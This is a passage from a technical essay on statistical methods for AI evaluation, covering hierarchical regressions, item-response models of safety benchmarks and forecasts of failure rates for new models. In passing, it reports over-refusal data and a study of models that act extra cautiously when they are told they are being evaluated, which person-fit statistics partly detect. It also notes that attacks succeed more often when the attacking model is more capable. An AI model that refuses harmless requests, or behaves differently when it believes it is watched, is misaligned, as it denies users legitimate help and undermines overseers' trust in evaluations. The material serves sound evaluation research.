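The second example adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 items. GPT-4o does better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the coding benchmark DS-1000 (95% intervals of 0.47 to 0.53 and 0.34 to 0.40, respectively). Its lead is smaller on the reading benchmark BoolQ (0.80 to 0.83 and 0.75 to 0.78). Ordinary t-tests show the same two differences.

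This regression pools across models by drawing both models' overall effects from one population, but it draws the domain and benchmark effects separately for each model. It therefore does not use DS-1000's difficulty for one model as evidence that the benchmark is probably hard for the other. A crossed benchmark effect would allow that inference.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Under this rule, two models can count as equivalent only because one of them has little data. A model that gets 5 of 10 items right has an interval from about 23% to 77% under a uniform prior, which contains the interval of any well-tested model with a score near 50%. The posterior distribution of the difference between the two scores would show how large a difference remains plausible.

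### Ten runs of each GAIA task

In the third example, four models attempt GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that require tools such as web browsing. The planned design has ten runs per task, and o1 and o3-mini run at several levels of reasoning effort. The data contain 11,650 runs. On most tasks, a model succeeds every time or fails every time.

A binomial regression with a common effect for each task does not fit this pattern well, because a task effect shifts all four models by the same amount. Luettgau and colleagues therefore use a beta-binomial regression, which gives each combination of model, task and effort its own success rate θ:

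θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

logit(p) = model + difficulty + γ × effort + task

When φ is small, most values of θ lie near 0 or 1. The correlation between two runs of the same combination is ρ = 1/(φ + 1), and R runs are equivalent to R/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) independent ones. With φ = 1, ten runs on each of 165 tasks are equivalent to 300 independent runs instead of 1,650, and more runs of the same tasks could not raise that number above 330. In a safety test, ten clean runs of one scenario may therefore be little better than two clean runs of different scenarios.

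According to an information criterion, the beta-binomial regression would predict new data better than a binomial one. The estimated effect of reasoning effort is positive for o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty, and for o1 on easy and medium tasks but not hard ones. Luettgau and colleagues also count the comparison of regressions as evidence that effort matters. But the regression without effort is binomial, so part of its worse fit may come from treating repeated runs as independent. Comparing beta-binomial regressions with and without effort would isolate the effect of effort.

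*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compares hierarchical regression with three simpler methods: naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, and a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related results. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased scores and could produce spurious differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical estimates of the reasoning effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

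This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate. A narrow prior can stabilise estimates by holding them near the population centre regardless of the data, as in the example with 20 items per domain.

### Reliability on agent leaderboards

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a ranking of models depends on the scaffolds and tasks used to produce it. The main data set has 29,923 runs of 54 models through 13 scaffolds, on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The paper uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that separates the differences an evaluator wants to measure from those caused by the test conditions.

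For each benchmark, they fit a logit regression with random effects for tasks, models and scaffolds, and for each pair of these. The model–scaffold effect, for instance, captures how well a particular model works with a particular scaffold. Let V_M be the variance between models, V_TM the task–model variance, V_MS the model–scaffold variance and V_e the remaining variance of a single run, which is π²/3 on the log-odds scale. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

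V_M / [V_M + V_TM/t + V_MS/s + V_e/(ts)]

A value of 1 means that differences between models account for all the variation that can affect the ranking. The measure excludes the overall effect of a scaffold, because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change the ranking.

If an evaluator wants to rank complete systems, each consisting of one model in one scaffold, differences between scaffolds become part of what the ranking should measure. With V_S for the variance between scaffolds and V_TS for the task–scaffold variance, the reliability is

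(V_M + V_S + V_MS) / [V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_TM + V_TS + V_e)/t]

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. The high figures for systems depend partly on V_S, which Hardy and colleagues have to estimate from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. They use a half-t prior with a scale of 2.5 for every standard deviation, 25 times the scale that HiBayES uses for differences between domains. With so few scaffolds, this prior allows large values of V_S, which raise the reliability of systems.

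In the formula for models, increasing the number of tasks without limit removes V_TM/t and V_e/(ts) but leaves V_MS/s. Hardy and colleagues find that this would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. They also calculate how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. Agreement is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published scientific results, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web. The 95% range for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58, so agreement there is uncertain and may not be poor.

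A second regression covers all nine benchmarks together and adds terms for how model and scaffold effects vary between benchmarks. The table uses the standard deviations from this regression to compare four ways of allocating 900 runs per model.

| Design | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|
| One benchmark, one scaffold, 900 tasks | 0.46 |
| One benchmark, three scaffolds, 300 tasks | 0.59 |
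| Nine benchmarks, one scaffold, 100 tasks each | 0.75 |
| Nine benchmarks, three scaffolds, 33 tasks each | 0.87 |

With only 100 tasks, the first design would reach 0.45. Hardy and colleagues report a similar gain, from 0.44 to 0.75, from spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks. They project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of tests.

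The gain from extra scaffolds is less certain, because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The 95% range for the model–scaffold standard deviation is 0.05 to 0.61. Varying only this standard deviation across that range would change the reliability of the third design from about 0.90 to 0.58.

Hardy and colleagues also compare their model effects with four outside benchmarks. The rank correlation averages 0.79, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores. It is higher on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons have only six or seven models, and every bootstrap interval for the improvement includes zero.

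### Choosing models or systems as the units

The unit should depend on the decision that the estimate will inform. A company that deploys one model in one scaffold needs the failure rate of that system, so it should treat each combination of model and scaffold as a unit and pool the records of comparable systems. A developer that releases a model for others to build on needs to know how it behaves across scaffolds, including untested ones. The units are then models, and differences between scaffolds add to the uncertainty about each model.

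If an evaluator tests four models through three scaffolds each and enters the results as twelve exchangeable units, the estimate of how much models differ would look far more precise than four models can support. The three results for each model share that model's strengths and weaknesses, so the analysis has only four independent draws from the population of models. A regression with separate model and scaffold effects avoids this error, but its estimate of how much models differ still rests on only four models.

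Reliability also depends on which models the evaluator compares. If they are all close in ability, V_M is small and the ranking is unreliable even on a good test. But a small V_M helps someone estimating one model's failure rate, because the other models' records provide more information about it.

### Weighting tasks by use and grouping similar prompts

A benchmark's mixture of tasks rarely matches what users ask a model to do. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) weight the results by an operational profile, the distribution of tasks in actual use. Operational profiles come from software reliability engineering, where the same program can have different failure rates for different users.

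Their beta-binomial regression partially pools subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++, within a domain. It treats domains as independent and analyses each model separately, so it does not pool across models. The overall success rate is

p = Σ W_i p_i

where p_i is the success rate in domain i and W_i is that domain's share of use. With the HiBayES estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a user whose tasks are 90% coding and 10% reasoning would see a success rate of 51%. With the shares reversed, it would be 80%.

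The same framework estimates the chance of completing n future tasks without a failure by averaging pⁿ over the posterior for the success rate p. If a model has passed 20 of 20 tests and the prior is uniform, its expected success rate is 95.5%. Raising that figure to the 50th power gives a 10% chance of 50 successes in a row, but averaging over the posterior gives 30%, because the true rate may be much closer to 1. Both calculations assume independent tasks, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

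They replace each single hyperprior with a range of hyperpriors and report the resulting range of posteriors. They criticise HiBayES for using non-informative priors, but its half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 is highly informative. Reporting results across a range of priors would have shown how informative it is.

Prompts within one benchmark can also overlap. Attack benchmarks often contain many versions of the same trick, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups prompts automatically by similarity of meaning and treats the number of groups as unknown. All prompts in a group share one success rate, and each group counts equally towards the overall score. The groups have separate uniform priors, so the method pools data fully within groups but not between them.

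The study tested two small models on four attack benchmarks. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one benchmark, which model scored higher depended on how the prompts were grouped. The simple averages were 31% for the first model and 21% for the second. One version of the grouping method gave 26% and 24%, while groups labelled by hand gave 20% and 23%.

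Equal weights for groups suit an evaluator who wants to cover many kinds of attack. If attackers mostly try one kind, weights from an operational profile would be better for predicting failures in use.

### How much other models' results are worth

The spread between models is hard to estimate from the two or four models in the HiBayES examples. The 54 models in the leaderboard data provide more evidence, although some are the same model run at different levels of reasoning effort, so they are not independent. Hardy and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.78 between models on the log-odds scale, with a 95% range from 0.52 to 1.07. At 0.78, a model at the 95th percentile has 13 times the odds of success of one at the 5th.

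A new model on one benchmark, in one scaffold, will also differ from the others in how it handles that benchmark and that scaffold. Adding these variances gives a total of 1.31. The approximation used for historical controls in clinical trials then gives the value of the other models' results as an effective sample size:

1 / [p(1 − p) × 1.31]

For tasks that a typical model solves half the time, this is about three runs of the new model, even if the population centre is known exactly. For a failure with a typical rate of 2%, it would be about 39 runs, which is comparable to the number of runs in many safety tests. But the 1.31 comes from success on ordinary tasks, and the leaderboard data do not show whether models differ more or less in how often they fail a safety test.

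## Item-response models that place AI models and test items on one scale

The leaderboard regressions account for differences in task difficulty. Item-response models, which psychologists developed for examinations, also account for how sharply each task separates strong candidates from weak ones. Each question or prompt is an item, and AI models take the place of students. In a safety test, a safe response counts as a correct answer.

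### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the probability rises around that point:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

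An item's information measures how much one response to it narrows the estimate of ability:

I = a² P(1 − P)

It is largest when the AI model is equally likely to pass or fail.

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predicted probabilities, so the analyst has to fix the scale, usually by giving the abilities a standard normal distribution. This is a population variability distribution over AI models, with the same role as the gamma distribution of failure rates over plants. Because its standard deviation is fixed at 1, an item's discrimination, a, is the between-model standard deviation of the log-odds of passing that item.

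An analyst can fit the item parameters by parametric empirical Bayes and then estimate each AI model's ability. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) explains that the items can also share a prior with its own hyperparameters, which partially pools their estimates.

The Rasch counts model is an item-response model with the same form as the gamma–Poisson model of the German plants. In *D-Optimal Design for the Rasch Counts Model with Multiple Binary Predictors* (2018), the number of correct answers follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the person's ability times the task's easiness, and ability follows a gamma distribution. Ability corresponds to the failure rate and easiness to operating hours.

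### One item worked by hand

Suppose an item is a harmful request with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of −1, so most AI models refuse it.

| Ability of the AI model | Chance of failing the item | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 0 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.024 |

Before a new AI model responds, its ability has a standard normal prior. The peak of the posterior after one response (x = 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) is the value of θ that satisfies

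θ = a(x − P)

A pass moves the estimate from 0 to 0.21, and a failure moves it from 0 to −0.84. The failure moves it further because it was less likely.

The prior carries one unit of information. Ten items like this one give 5.6 units for an AI model with an ability of −1, so the prior has about 15% of the weight. For an AI model with an ability of 2, ten items give only 0.24 units, so the prior has 80% of the weight, and it would take about 41 such items to match the prior's information.

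When failures are rare, P is close to 1 and the information is roughly a² times the chance of failure. The total information from a test is then proportional to the expected number of failures. Having few failures therefore limits the precision of estimates from an item-response model, just as it limits the precision of estimates from a plant's record.

### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

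Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fit the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and responses from up to 192 AI models. They fit each benchmark separately, so every AI model has eight abilities. They then use factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete scores to find how many underlying traits could explain the correlations between those abilities.

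One factor explains 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The table shows how the benchmarks group under three factors and how the study scores the responses.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
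| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench score an AI model higher for refusing harmful requests, and the abilities they measure correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard scores a model higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and the ability it measures correlates with the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. How strictly a model refuses requests is almost unrelated to how truthful it is.

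A single pooled "safety" rate is misleading. One AI model might refuse 95% of harmful requests and answer 50% of harmless ones, while another refuses 75% and answers 70%. Both average 72.5%, although the second complies with five times as many harmful requests. A hierarchical model with one safety effect per AI model would also shift estimates in the wrong direction, because it would treat strict refusals on HarmBench as evidence of good results on OR-Bench-Hard. The hierarchical model needs a separate ability for each kind of failure in each AI model, with correlations between these abilities.

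The number of factors is less certain. Some of the study's criteria indicate two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. The factors also coincide with the scoring methods. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it groups with TruthfulQA, and the two benchmarks scored by string matching form a factor of their own. Some of the separation could come from the scoring methods, and rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would test this. Scoring does not readily explain the conflict between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, because language models score both.

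### Thousands of items and fewer than 200 test-takers

Examinations for people often have thousands of test-takers, whereas this study has far more items than AI models. If all the AI models above some ability happen to pass an item and all those below it fail, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's discrimination goes to infinity. The items that look most useful may then look that way because of chance.

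Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measure the problem by splitting the AI models into two halves and fitting each half separately. Without priors on the item parameters, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half keep only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item intercept, the items keep 68% and 76%. Even with the priors, roughly a quarter to a third of the best items' apparent advantage was chance, though a fit to all the AI models should be more stable than a fit to half of them.

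The data also leave some doubt about whether to estimate discriminations at all. Likelihood-ratio tests reject the one-parameter model on all eight benchmarks, but that model has the better score on seven of them under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. The study keeps the two-parameter model because the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark.

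### Short adaptive tests

An adaptive test uses the fitted items to choose what to ask a new AI model.

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0.
2. Give the AI model the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Update the estimate with the response.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues test this by fitting the items to 75% of the AI models and predicting the full benchmark scores of the rest, over 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items give 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and the rankings from the adaptive items correlate at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer. By 50 items, random selection predicts the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

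A fixed 25-item test for refusal strictness has a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random items. An error of 4.7 points is small enough to compare ordinary AI models but too large to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%.

In a concurrent study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. They hold out ten AI models at a time and check how well a short test reproduces the models' ranking. The table shows how many adaptive items are needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation that the same number of random items achieves.

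| Benchmark | Items | AI models | Adaptive items needed | Correlation from random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

The method fails on SafetyBench, where 3,000 adaptive items reach only 0.82 and about 556 random items reach 0.90. With ten AI models held out, only 19 remain to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 items, so many of the chosen items may appear highly discriminating only by chance. But WMDP also had 19 models, and the method gained a little there. On HarmBench, random items do as well as adaptive ones, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear gain from adaptive items. The two studies use different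 AI models, and one predicts scores while the other predicts rankings.

The Anthropic Red Team results also show that the standard normal population can fit badly. Of the 77 AI models, 67 have safety scores above 0.95, and their estimated abilities run from 1.19 to 6.06. A standard normal distribution would put only about nine of the 77 above 1.19. The abilities are probably this high because the study also gives item difficulties a prior centred on zero, so near-perfect scores require high abilities. A new AI model's estimate starts at zero, below almost all earlier estimates, so a short test would leave it too low.

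### Inferring an agent's full score from a tenth of the tasks

A good ranking does not guarantee a good estimate of the rate. *HSPR* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. One existing method tests new agents on the tasks that about half of the earlier agents solved. It ranks the new agents almost perfectly, but their success rate on those tasks differs from their score on the full set by 23 percentage points on average.

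HSPR, short for Hierarchical Score Posterior Recovery, estimates the full score directly. It first fits an item-response model to earlier agents and groups together tasks on which those agents had identical records of success and failure. For a new agent, the item-response model predicts a success rate p for each group, but the agent's true rate q may differ:

q ~ Beta(cp, c(1 − p)),  c = κ/(p(1 − p))

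A smaller κ allows larger departures from the prediction. Each result updates the estimates of the agent's ability and the rate for that task's group. HSPR usually selects the next task that most reduces the expected variance of the full score. The final estimate combines the observed successes with the predicted successes on tasks the agent has not attempted.

Chen and colleagues test HSPR on four sets of tasks from the SWE-bench family, with a budget of 10% of the tasks. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

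| Task set | Tasks | Agents | Mean error, random tasks | Mean error, HSPR | Largest error, HSPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 300 | 35 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Verified | 500 | 70 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Full | 2,294 | 14 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Pro | 730 | 14 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

About half of the gain comes from choosing tasks adaptively. The mean error over the four sets is 4.5 points for the plain success rate on random tasks, 3.1 for HSPR's estimator on random tasks, and 1.7 for the full method. Removing the uncertain group rates from the full method raises its error only to 1.8, and the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. The group rates help mainly on Full, where the groups are largest.

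The new agents in these tests may use the same base model as the earlier ones or a similar scaffold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested HSPR on substantially different kinds of agent, and that its uncertainty ranges depend on tasks within a group being exchangeable.

### Items that every AI model passes

An item that every AI model passes, or that every one fails, does not help rank them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove such items and those without valid answers, which leaves 5,067 of the 5,255 items. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items with a variance of 0.01 or less when they choose fixed subsets. With at most 82 AI models, that rule removes exactly the items on which all the models agree.

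This is reasonable for ranking, but not for estimating the rate of a rare, severe failure. If every AI model so far has refused to help with a certain weapon, a shortened test would leave out that request, but a new model that agrees is the case an evaluator most needs to find. Even if the item stayed in the pool, an adaptive test would seldom select it, because an item with a 1% chance of failure provides about 4% as much information as an equally discriminating item with a 50% chance.

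Seeing no failures on an item across all AI models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collect one response per item from each of 192 models. If each model failed an item in 1 of every 200 runs on average, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing no failures on that item in their data.

HSPR shows that an analyst can keep such items. The equivalent items in HSPR are tasks that no earlier agent solved, which make up 41% of the Full set. New agents solved 1.8% of them, which adds about 0.8 percentage points to the full score, slightly more than HSPR's mean error on that set. HSPR puts all of these roughly 947 tasks in one group with an uncertain success rate. Suppose the predicted rate is 2% and κ is 1, the value the method selected for this set. One unexpected success would then raise the expected rate to 3.9% and the expected number of successes in the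 group from 19 to 37, before any change in the agent's estimated ability.

A safety evaluator could apply the same approach to items that every AI model has passed, so that one failure would sharply raise the expected number of other failures. Whether this is appropriate depends on how similar the items are. A failure on one request for weapons advice may be strong evidence about similar requests but weak evidence about requests for medical advice.

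### When a new AI model breaks the pattern

Estimated abilities and difficulties depend on which AI models are in the sample. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are specific to that population, not intrinsic to the items. Adding safer AI models to the sample can lower an existing model's estimated ability even if its behaviour has not changed.

The order of difficulty can also change. Psychometricians say an item shows differential item functioning when its difficulty differs between groups of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for such differences between language versions of the same benchmark, but they could also arise between older and newer AI models, for example if a developer trains against one kind of attack.

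Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, test how well predictions carry over to stronger AI models on seven capability benchmarks. An item-response method using 10% of the questions has a typical error of 2.4 percentage points when the AI models used for fitting resemble the new ones. The error rises to 4.3 when the method is fitted on the weaker half of models and tested on the top 30%, worse than the 3.8 from a plain average of random questions. Holding out a whole family, such as Meta's Llama, raises the error only from 2.3 to 2.6, so a difference in strength increased the error more than a difference in developer.

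Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, also find that prediction gets much worse for stronger AI models, across 11 methods and 19 benchmarks. *Zipbench* (2026) reports nearly the same error for an item-response method whether it was fitted to weaker AI models (3.9 points) or to those in the middle (3.7). Both figures come from tests on AI models outside the fitted range, so they don't show how much extrapolation adds to the error, and both are close to the error Bowyer and colleagues report for extrapolation.

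Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer a partial remedy in person-fit statistics, which test whether an AI model's pattern of passes and failures is plausible at its estimated ability. They use l_z:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

A strongly negative l_z means the AI model failed easy items while passing hard ones. Suppose an AI model should pass each of 40 items on a test 80% of the time and one further item 99% of the time. Failing the 99% item lowers l_z by about 1.3.

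The study tests l_z on AI models whose prompt says they are under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applies only to one category of harm or after a trigger phrase, l_z flags 57 of 61 runs. When it applies to every item, l_z flags only 11 of 31, because a uniformly cautious AI model resembles an ordinary one with a higher ability. Comparing an AI model's estimated ability with its past ability flags 84% of these uniform cases. The l_z threshold flags 10% of ordinary AI models. The study did not test AI models trained to behave differently under evaluation.

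Person-fit statistics also work poorly with the shortest adaptive tests. These tests select items that the AI model has about an even chance of passing, and at exactly P = 0.5 every pattern of responses is equally likely, so l_z cannot detect anything. l_z also cannot include the deleted items, because they have no estimated difficulty.

An evaluator could add a random sample of the items that every earlier AI model passed. The sample would need about 150 items to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure from a new AI model that fails 2% of such items. That is far more than the ten items that are enough for a good ranking.

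## Predicting the failure rate of a new, more capable AI model

In the item-response studies, prediction error grew when the new AI models were stronger than those used for fitting, even though the predictions used the new models' answers to some of the questions. A developer may have to plan safeguards before it has any results from a new model, which is often more capable than every model on record. If failure rates change with capability, a population distribution centred on older models is a poor prior for the new one.

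### From one population to a line

A regression lets the centre of the population move with a covariate, which is a measured characteristic of each unit such as its age or capability. For unit i with covariate xᵢ,

ln λᵢ = α + βxᵢ + uᵢ,  uᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

where α is the intercept, β the slope and uᵢ the unit effect. With β = 0, this is the lognormal population again. Otherwise τ measures only the spread that the covariate leaves unexplained, and only the unit effects need to be exchangeable.

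Reliability engineers use such regressions for plant age, vendor and design. Age enters as a number, and vendor or design enters as a 0-or-1 variable whose coefficient is the difference in log rate between the two groups.

*Application of Bayesian Methods for Age-dependent Reliability Analysis* (Alzbutas and Iešmantas, 2012) studies electrical instrumentation and control components at 20 reactors. The components failed once in 127 component-years during their first year of age, and 15 times in 85 component-years during their fifteenth. The paper fits five curves to the failure rate and, as an exercise, forecasts year 15 from the first 14 years.

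Three of the curves are easy to refit by maximum likelihood. For year 15, the straight line predicts 4.9 failures, the power law 5.0 and the log-linear curve 6.2, but there were actually 15. Under the log-linear curve, the probability of a count that high is less than 1%, even after allowing for uncertainty in the fitted values. Averaging the three curves would not have helped, since all three forecasts are far too low. Alzbutas and Iešmantas prefer averaging because it gives a narrower interval than the log-linear curve alone, but that doesn't show that the averaged forecast is accurate.

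Age may not be the only reason for the jump. The 85 component-years in year 15 are equivalent to about four reactors with 20 components each, whereas all 20 reactors contributed in year 6. The few reactors old enough to reach year 15 could be worse for reasons other than age. A forecast for the most capable AI model has the same weakness, because few models are close to it in capability.

### Candidate covariates for AI models

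| Covariate | Why it might predict failures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index, a combined score from many benchmarks | Ability affects both mistakes and the harm a model can do | The new model must take the benchmarks first |
| Training compute | It is often fixed before training starts | Developers may not publish it, and methods change how much capability it buys |
| Release date | It is known for every model | It stands for many causes at once |
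| Developer | Models from one developer share data and methods | Most developers have few models |
| Safeguards, such as refusal training and filters | They act directly on failures | They are hard to put on one scale |

A regression can combine several of these. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each model a set of latent abilities that depend on its size, its training data and a random effect for its family:

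ability = family effect + slope × covariates

An analyst can predict the score of an untested model in a known family by drawing the regression parameters from their approximate sampling distribution, the family effect from its posterior, and then a score. Repeating these draws many times gives a prediction interval.

Their data cover 285 models in 170 families, fewer than two models per family on average, so many family effects are estimated from a single model. They also treat a fine-tuned model as a separate family from its base model, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, so forecasting safety failures involves the same difficulty.

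### The prediction interval

Suppose the failure rates of n models are known exactly. Let yᵢ = ln λᵢ, and let Sxx be the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)². The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Sxx

and the forecast for a new model at x₀ is ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄). Its error has three independent parts:

- τ²/n, from the height of the line at the centre of the data
- τ²(x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx, from the slope
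- τ², from the new model's own unit effect

The analyst adds the three variances and replaces τ with the residual standard deviation s. The 95% interval for the log rate is then

ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄) ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

where t comes from a Student distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A Bayesian regression with flat priors on α, β and ln τ gives the same interval. The flat prior on ln τ is harmless here only because the example treats the rates as known.

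In a hypothetical example, eight models are evenly spaced from 141 to 155 on a capability index, and the fitted failure rate falls from 4% at 141 to 1% at 155. The mean index is 148, Sxx is 168, s is 0.7 and t is 2.45.

| Capability of the new model | Forecast | Factor either way | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 2.0% | 6.2 | 0.33% to 12% |
| 155 | 1.0% | 7.7 | 0.13% to 7.7% |
| 160 | 0.61% | 11 | 0.055% to 6.8% |
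| 167 | 0.30% | 22 | 0.014% to 6.8% |

From 155 to 167, the forecast falls by more than two thirds, but the upper limit barely changes. A safety case that requires a failure rate below 5% would fail at both points.

The example ignores the sampling error in each older model's rate. If each rate came from only four failures and the true spread between models were 0.7, the factor would be about 6.5 at 148 and 37 at 167.

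Nearly 90% of the variance at 148 comes from the new model's own unit effect, while two thirds of the variance at 167 comes from the slope. Ten models at each of the eight positions would cut the factor at 167 to 4.7, but no number of models could reduce it below 3.9, because the new model's own unit effect would remain. Adding a single model at 161 to the original eight would halve the factor to 11, so one record close to the new model is unusually useful.

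### Predictions tested on other models

Early attempts used scale as the covariate. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* relates scores to training compute for 36 model sizes and finds that an S-shaped curve predicts aggregate scores moderately well. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) reports that predictions are good when the prompt contains more worked examples than before, but that extrapolating to larger models "remains challenging".

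In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used capability instead of compute as the predictor. They reduced the benchmark scores of 77 models to three components, which explain about 97% of the variation, and used these as covariates in a logistic regression for performance on harder tasks. They fitted the regression to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. These predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute, probably because model families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

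Ruan and his co-authors also published their formulas in May 2024, checked them that September on 20 newer models, and report that the predictions held up. Fixing the formulas in advance makes this better evidence than most hold-out tests, although four months is short. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these observational laws as more accurate than laws based on compute or parameter counts.

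The method needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, and it was used to predict capabilities such as arithmetic and tool use. Success at arithmetic tends to follow from general ability, but whether a model refuses a harmful request depends much more on what its developer trained it to do. Accurate forecasts of capabilities are therefore only weak evidence that the method can forecast refusals.

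*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) provides some direct evidence on a safety failure, using more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. Attacks succeed more often when the attacker is more capable, and less often as targets become more capable relative to the attacker. Four of the earliest Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability would suggest. The pairings share a much smaller number of targets, so there are fewer independent unit effects than pairings.

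*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) predicts where a model will fail instead of how often. The method clusters tasks by which models fail them. It then leaves one model out and uses the most similar remaining models to predict the clusters in which that model fails more than half the tasks. The score is the AUC, the chance that a cluster where the model fails more than half the tasks gets a higher predicted failure rate than one where it doesn't (0.5 for guessing).

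Predictions based on the five most similar models have an average AUC of 0.84 over 17 models, ranging from 0.51 for Yi-34B to 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini. Using only the most similar model raises the average to 0.88, while a majority vote of all the other models gets 0.74. The AUC is above 0.94 for each of six models tested through their developers' interfaces. Saban attributes the lower scores to older open models with results on only three of the six benchmarks.

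Faulty grading may also explain the high scores. The analysis keeps 1,253 tasks that at least one of four frontier models failed, and all four failed 836 of them. Of those 836, 453 come from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and 356 from the multiple-choice test MMLU. Frontier models normally do well on both, so much of this shared failure probably reflects faulty grading. When a grading fault affects every model in the same way, the left-out model's failures are easy to predict. Saban also states that the left-out models came from the same capability range as the rest and makes no claim about much stronger ones.

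### Why random hold-out flatters a regression

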